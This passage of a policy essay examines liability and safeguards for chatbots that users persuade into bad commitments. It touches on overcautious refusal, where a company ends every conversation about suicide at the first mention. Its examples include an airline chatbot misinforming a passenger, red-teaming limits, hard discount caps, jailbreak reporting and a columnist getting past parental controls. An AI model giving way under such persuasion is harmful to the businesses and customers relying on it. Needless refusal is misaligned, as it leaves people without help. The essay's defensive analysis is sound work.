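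A business is generally responsible for what the chatbot on its website tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute foreseeability and fault. Connecticut is introducing a law that prevents employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Frankel (2026) in *AI Reporter*.

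The passenger in *Moffatt* asked an honest question. A customer who dictates the seller's acceptance, as Chris Bakke did, is in a much weaker position, because contract law in the US and Britain doesn't usually let someone take advantage of an offer they know to be a mistake. The law can protect both honest customers and businesses, provided somebody can show whether the customer was honest. In the Watsonville case, Fullpath had logs, but the public had only screenshots that nobody could verify.

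Security guidance is meant to prevent such disputes. OWASP, the security organisation behind the AIVSS scoring project, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. One is "excessive agency", giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. OWASP recommends removing unnecessary tools, having a person approve high-impact actions, and using ordinary software instead of the model to control access. It also advises against relying on a system prompt to keep secrets or enforce strict limits. In its voluntary profile for generative AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends red-teaming, monitoring after release and planning how to handle incidents.

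Internal policies contain similar requirements. LeadDev's *"Vibe hacking" signals seismic shift for engineering leaders* (2025) advises companies to audit prompt histories, log AI-written code, restrict access by role and run regular red-teaming exercises. It uses "vibe hacking" to mean AI-assisted cybercrime, but logs and access limits are just as useful against customers who try to talk a company's AI out of its intended behaviour.

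The advantage of a fixed limit is that it works even when persuasion succeeds. A simple formula shows how much difference it makes:

Expected loss = attempts × P(success) × largest commitment the chatbot can make

Suppose that 3,000 people try to talk a shop's chatbot into a bad deal, 1% succeed, and the chatbot can give away up to $20,000 each time. The expected loss is at most $600,000. Training that halves the success rate reduces this limit to $300,000. A rule in the checkout software that caps discounts at $200 reduces it to $6,000 without making the model any harder to persuade.

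Caps enforced by the checkout software can't stop a chatbot from insulting a customer or giving dangerous medical advice, because the harm lies in the words themselves. Human approval can also fail, because staff who approve hundreds of routine requests a day may stop reading them closely. Because OWASP's and NIST's guidance is voluntary, the small businesses most likely to buy a ready-made chatbot are probably the least likely to follow it.

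### Weighing the policy options

Governments could require every developer to test a model against persuasion before releasing it. The research suggests what such a test should include: several wordings of each social cue, long conversations, repeated attempts and the developer's largest models as well as its smallest. The difficulty is that a clean result proves less than it appears to. If testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as this, at the usual 95% confidence level:

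upper limit ≈ 3 / n

If testers try a thousand times to talk a model out of its intended behaviour and fail every time, the true success rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 successes in a million real attempts. This estimate also assumes that real users behave like the testers, but users learn from each other and change their approach after every fix. Testing before release can catch a weak model, but it can't justify a promise that no user will succeed later.

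Incident reporting would reveal some of what testing misses. Outsiders now see mainly the cases that developers choose to publish. Matthew Raine wrote in his answers to the US Senate, *Questions for the Record* (2025), that "Transparency and accountability must be the rule". According to Frankel, House lawmakers were considering a bipartisan proposal in mid-2026 that would require large developers of frontier models to report safety incidents and undergo audits, and would subject them to penalties.

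Developers would also have to report how many similar requests their models refused, or nobody could tell whether persuasion was becoming more effective. There are good reasons to keep the wording of a successful jailbreak out of public reports, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness it exploits.

Reporting users to the authorities is a different matter from reporting incidents. Families of victims of a mass shooting in Canada have sued OpenAI, which told a California federal court in November 2026 that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities of credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). A therapist knows the patient, whereas most of the conversations a filter flags may be false alarms, because real threats are rare. This is a strong argument against reporting every flag to the police, but a weaker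 one against reporting a conversation that trained staff have read and judged to contain a real threat.

Identity checks make pretexts much less useful, because a stranger can no longer gain access just by sounding convincing. Courts can also use account controls. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). But such an order does little if the person can open another account. If companies identified every user to prevent this, people with embarrassing or politically dangerous questions would have good reason to stay away. Identity checks are therefore easier to justify for a few hazardous capabilities than for chatbots in general.

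Liability would give developers a reason to find weaknesses that no regulator has thought of. American judges sometimes decide negligence with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which someone is careless if they omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the reduction in the chance of harm and L the size of the loss. As a hypothetical example, if a safeguard prevented one $10 million injury in every 10 million conversations, it would be worth up to $1 per conversation. The persuasion experiments suggest that P is often larger than a developer might like to claim, and Cunningham and colleagues' low-compute probe suggests that the computing part of B can be very small.

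The rest of B is harder to estimate because it includes the harm from wrongly refusing someone. A company that fears lawsuits may end every conversation about suicide at the first mention, which would protect it in court but might leave a frightened person with nobody to talk to. Litigation is also slow. Swift expects the California cases to last for years, by which time the models they concern will be long out of use. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg allowed a related suit against OpenAI to continue, but Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that he decided only whether the suit duplicated a case in state court.

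Teaching users is the cheapest option and probably the easiest to oversell. Some lessons from the research are simple enough for a school or a product notice. When a model gives way after an hour of argument, that doesn't show the user was right, and asking the same question in a new conversation may show how much the pressure affected the first answer. These lessons could help people who push a model off course by accident. They won't restrain anyone who does so on purpose, and a person in crisis would find them hard to apply. Parents can't fully make up for that. In an article that Raine cites, a Washington Post columnist describes getting past ChatGPT's new parental controls in minutes.
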